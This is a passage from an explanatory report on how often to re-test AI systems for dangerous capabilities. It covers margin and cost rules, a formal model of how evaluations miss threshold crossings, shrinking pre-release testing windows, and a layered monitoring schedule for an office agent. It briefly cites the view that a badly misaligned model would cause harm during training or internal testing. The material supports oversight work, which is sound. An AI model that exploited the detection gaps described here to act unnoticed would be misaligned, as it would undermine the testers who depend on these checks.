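Because time horizons grow exponentially, it is easiest to measure everything in doublings. Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 8 hours on simulated cyberattacks, and the developer has set a threshold of 64 hours. The distance is three doublings (8 to 16, 16 to 32 and 32 to 64). The developer allows one doubling for better elicitation and half a doubling for measurement error, which leaves 1.5 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the next test is due in:

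(3 − 1 − 0.5) × 3.6 = 5.4 months

The rule and its numbers are only an illustration, but engineers use similar rules to decide when to inspect structures and machines. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) sets the next inspection early enough so that the chance of a breakdown before then stays below a chosen limit. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) describes a method that schedules an inspection just before the yearly probability of failure reaches a preset level.

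A developer who chooses Q first can justify the size of the allowance. According to METR (2026), the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. Suppose this is the top of a 95% confidence interval and the error is normally distributed on the doubling scale. An allowance of half a doubling then leaves about a 21% chance that the models have already passed the threshold when the next test is due, even if the other inputs are right. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an allowance of about one doubling, which shortens the time until the next test from 5.4 months to 3.6.

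### Wrong growth rates and sudden jumps

Using an outdated growth rate can do more harm than setting too small an allowance. A developer who still used the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), would wait 10.5 months before re-testing. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown from 8 hours to about 60 in that period, nearly reaching the threshold and leaving almost no room for the two allowances.

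The rate can also change between tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, the rate could rise again.

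The growth rate has to match the kind of task the threshold is based on. According to Naam, the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A threshold would need that slower rate if it is expressed in hours of ordinary office work, and METR's rate if it is expressed in benchmark hours.

Sudden jumps are harder to handle because models improve in steps, when new versions are released. Cotra gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That is 1.3 doublings, whereas doubling steadily every 3.6 months would have produced 0.7. Both estimates are noisy, so the real jump may have been smaller or larger.

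| Change to the example | Time to next test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.4 months |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 10.5 months |
| Doubling time of 1.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Measurement allowance of 1.2 doublings instead of 0.5 | 2.9 months |
| A new release 1.3 doublings better | 0.7 months |
| Elicitation allowance of 2.6 doublings instead of 1 | None left; test now |

The 2.6 doublings in the last row are one model's gain on cyber tasks when the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limit.

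To deal with jumps, a developer has to test each new model before use. Choosing an earlier test date isn't enough, because a release the day after a test can use up most of the margin. If no new model is released, the margin rule sets the deadline for the next test.

### A cost rule

Most deployed systems have no danger threshold. The owner of a customer service assistant, for example, mainly wants to avoid paying for too many tests or leaving a fault unnoticed for too long. Let c be the cost of a full test, r the number of material changes per month, and h the harm per month from an unnoticed change.

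If the owner tests every T months, testing costs c/T a month. Changes happen at random times, so each goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average, and the expected harm is hrT/2 a month. The total is:

Monthly cost = c/T + hrT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(hr))

If a test costs $50,000, a material change happens once every four months (r = 0.25), and an unnoticed change does $100,000 of harm a month, the best interval is √(100,000/25,000), or two months.

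| Interval | Testing, per month | Expected harm, per month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | $50,000 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| 2 months | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 months | $12,500 | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| 12 months | $4,167 | $150,000 | $154,167 |

Testing twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, adds only 25% to the total, so rough estimates of c, r and h are good enough. The total for testing once a year is about three times the total for testing every two months.

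This rule is an illustration too, but it is a simplified version of a standard calculation. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) adds up the costs of inspection, replacement and downtime, and calculates the expected downtime before an inspection at time τ as:

E[downtime] = ∫₀^τ (τ − t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of a failure at time t. If the failure rate r is low and constant, the expression above is approximately rτ²/2. Dividing that by the length of the interval and multiplying by h gives the harm term in the cost rule.

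The approximation adds the harm from a second unnoticed change to the harm from the first. If a system is either faulty or sound, so that a second change does no further harm, the exact formula gives 2.4 months instead of two. The rule also assumes that changes come at a steady rate, that a test always finds them, and that the owner fixes them immediately. If each test finds a given change only 80% of the time, some changes last through several tests, and the best interval falls to about 1.6 months.

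The rate of material changes is probably the hardest input to estimate. Chauvin and colleagues' average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about 0.07 a month, would give an interval of 3.7 months. But that average may include harmless changes, and it leaves out changes to a product's own prompt and tools.

The cost rule isn't suitable for rare disasters. It assumes that harm builds up each month and stops when someone finds the fault, but finding the fault doesn't undo the theft of a customer database. Nobody has a good estimate of h for a model that might help with a biological weapon, either. Those cases need the margin rule.

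### A formal model of dangerous-capability tests

Both rules assume that the test can detect the change. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, examine what happens when it can't.

One model places all dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and each test checks for danger at one level on that scale. An AI system has a true danger level, y, which nobody can see directly. Tests for dangers above y always come back negative, while tests for dangers below it may detect the danger or miss it. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

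How far the estimate falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, k, which can differ from one part of the scale to another. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is:

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ k(u) du)

If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance of missing a threshold that the system has passed by a distance d is e^(−kd). Testers can reduce this chance by making their tests more sensitive, but otherwise it falls only as the system becomes more dangerous.

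In the simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. They then repeat the comparison with sensitivity falling to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if testers could not afford to build harder tests. The reported results match sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5.

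| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The 40% comes from one unit of the scale at a sensitivity of 0.5 and four units at 0.1, which give e^(−(0.5 + 0.4)), or about 0.41. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it leaves out crossings that the testers never detect.

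In the simulations, testing fails in two ways. First, the tests hardly register further increases once systems pass level 6, so the estimate falls further behind the systems' actual level. Second, the crossing of the threshold is detected late when there are too few good tests just above it. If the threshold lies beyond the range of the good tests, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80%.

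Focusing only on severe dangers doesn't solve this. When Bova and colleagues reversed the two sensitivities, so that the good tests began at level 6, the testers detected the crossing about one step later than with good tests throughout. The testers also had little warning, because they couldn't estimate the danger well before the crossing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. They add that starting late costs more, because testers have to build the same tests in less time and know less about the trend.

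Under this model, testing more often may achieve nothing. Bova and colleagues assume that old tests keep giving the same results, so only tests between the old danger level and the new one provide information. If no such tests exist, monthly testing is no better than yearly testing. A re-testing schedule therefore also needs to cover when new tests will be built.

The average underestimate settles at 1/k, which gives a rough check on the margin rule's measurement allowance. If one unit of danger is one doubling, sensitive tests (k = 2) underestimate the level by half a doubling, the same as the allowance in the example. Weak tests (k = 0.5) underestimate it by two doublings. That leaves 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 doublings, so the developer would have to test again immediately with better tests.

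The model can't produce a real re-testing date. It assumes a single scale of danger and no false alarms, and Bova and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration. They found it hard to work out the sensitivity of published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also point out that prompt detection doesn't help if a company facing a deadline dismisses the warning as a false positive.

### How much time and access testers get

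A calculated date is useful only if someone can do the test by then. In July 2026, some outside testers said they had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share one connection to the model, and its usage is capped, so they can't run large tests in the time they have.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list from public documents, and a person checked some of the entries.

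| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
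| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The periods vary too much to show a steady decline, and many companies disclose nothing. But all the disclosed periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 before its release because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

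*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems. They can try basic prompts and existing benchmarks but usually have no time to build a harness for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. This weakens elicitation, so a developer relying on a one-week test should use a larger elicitation allowance in the margin rule. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, testers who can see the model's probabilities for each word need fewer samples to get a precise result.

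A longer test gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version released may be one that nobody outside the company has tested. If a test takes four weeks and the deadline is 5.4 months after the last test ends, the next test has to start within about 4.5 months. If the testers also need to build a new test as elaborate as the UK institute's Zero Energy network, which took five months, they should start building it about two weeks before the last test ends.

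Some proposals would guarantee a minimum testing period. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer register each version of a powerful model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The wait would also apply to internal use, except in emergencies. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. That is about half of the EU's 20 business days, but it covers a stage that outside testers have often not reached. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a badly misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

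Sometimes testers have no access to the model. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026, citing *Politico*). Extra time also doesn't help much if access is narrow. Apollo has a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, but its head of research says OpenAI has treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

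Testers are also short of capacity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or skip a release. Costs are rising too. A company that builds evaluations told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. If testers needed ten new flaws for each test, even at the lower price, the test in the earlier example would cost $550,000 instead of $50,000. Under the cost rule, testers would then run it every 6.6 months instead of every two, and the best models' time horizons would grow 3.6-fold between tests.

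### A layered schedule

Since full tests are slow and expensive, owners can combine them with cheaper checks, as engineers do for structures. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) describes inspections at fixed times, when the estimated risk passes a limit, or when monitoring data pass a limit. Earlier studies of single components found that simple rules with one fixed interval or one risk limit cost about the same as the mathematically optimal plan. This is some reason to prefer a simple schedule that people will follow, although an AI system is less predictable than a steel joint.

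A hypothetical electricity company uses an AI agent to write and run scripts on its office network. The agent uses a dated version of a commercial model. The company worries about ordinary mistakes, such as a script that deletes records, so it needs a work test. It also worries that someone could use the agent to attack the network, so it needs an attack test by an outside specialist.

| Layer | What the company does | When |
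| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant checks | Compares the model's outputs with saved ones | Every hour |
| | Runs a 100-item sentinel set | Every day |
| | Reads 50 randomly chosen sessions | Every week |
| Tests on events | Runs the work test, the attack test or both | Before a new model, tool or permission goes live; after a confirmed alarm or serious incident |
| Calendar limit | Runs the work test | Four months after the last one |
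| | Runs the attack test | Twelve months after the last one |

The four-month interval comes from the cost rule. Suppose the work test costs $20,000, an unnoticed fault does $50,000 of harm a month, and material changes happen once every four months. Without the constant checks, the best interval would be about 1.8 months. If the checks catch 80% of the changes, the scheduled test has only 0.05 changes a month left to find, and the best interval rises to √(40,000/2,500), or four months.

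The constant checks also lower the total cost, from about $22,000 a month for testing every 1.8 months to about $16,000. Both figures include the expected harm. Of the $16,000, the scheduled tests and the faults that only those tests can find account for $10,000. Running the work test after each change that the checks catch adds $4,000. The harm before the alarm, the occasional false alarm and the checks themselves add roughly $2,000 more.

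The twelve months come from the margin rule. Suppose the agent's time horizon on attacks is 8 hours and the company's limit is 64, as in the earlier example. The gap is three doublings. Because the weights are fixed, only better elicitation can close it, so the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply. If better elicitation adds one doubling every six months, and the company allows one doubling for measurement error, the remaining two would take a year. If the company then switches to a model that is 1.3 doublings better, the margin shrinks to about four months.

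The first year might go like this:

| Date | What happens | What the company does | Next work test due by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Launch | Runs both tests beforehand | 10 May |
| 3 March | The hourly check finds that outputs have shifted, but the sentinel score is steady | Runs a larger sentinel set, finds no decline and asks the vendor what changed | 10 May |
| 20 April | Staff want the agent to send email | Runs both tests before allowing it | 20 August |
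| 2 July | The sentinel score sets off an alarm | Confirms the fall, suspends the agent, fixes the fault and runs the work test | 2 November |
| 15 September | The vendor announces that it will withdraw the model in December | Runs both tests on the replacement before switching | 15 January |

In this example, events trigger each test before the calendar limit is reached. The limit is for quiet periods, when the checks raise no alarm and nobody can tell whether the system is stable or the checks are missing something. Giving the agent email access requires a new attack test even though the model is the same, because the agent could now ask an employee for a password.

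The vendor's withdrawal notice in September gives the company about eleven weeks, enough for a four-week test and some repairs. If the replacement fails, the company can keep the old version only until December. After that, the company would have to suspend the agent or limit it to tasks the replacement has passed.
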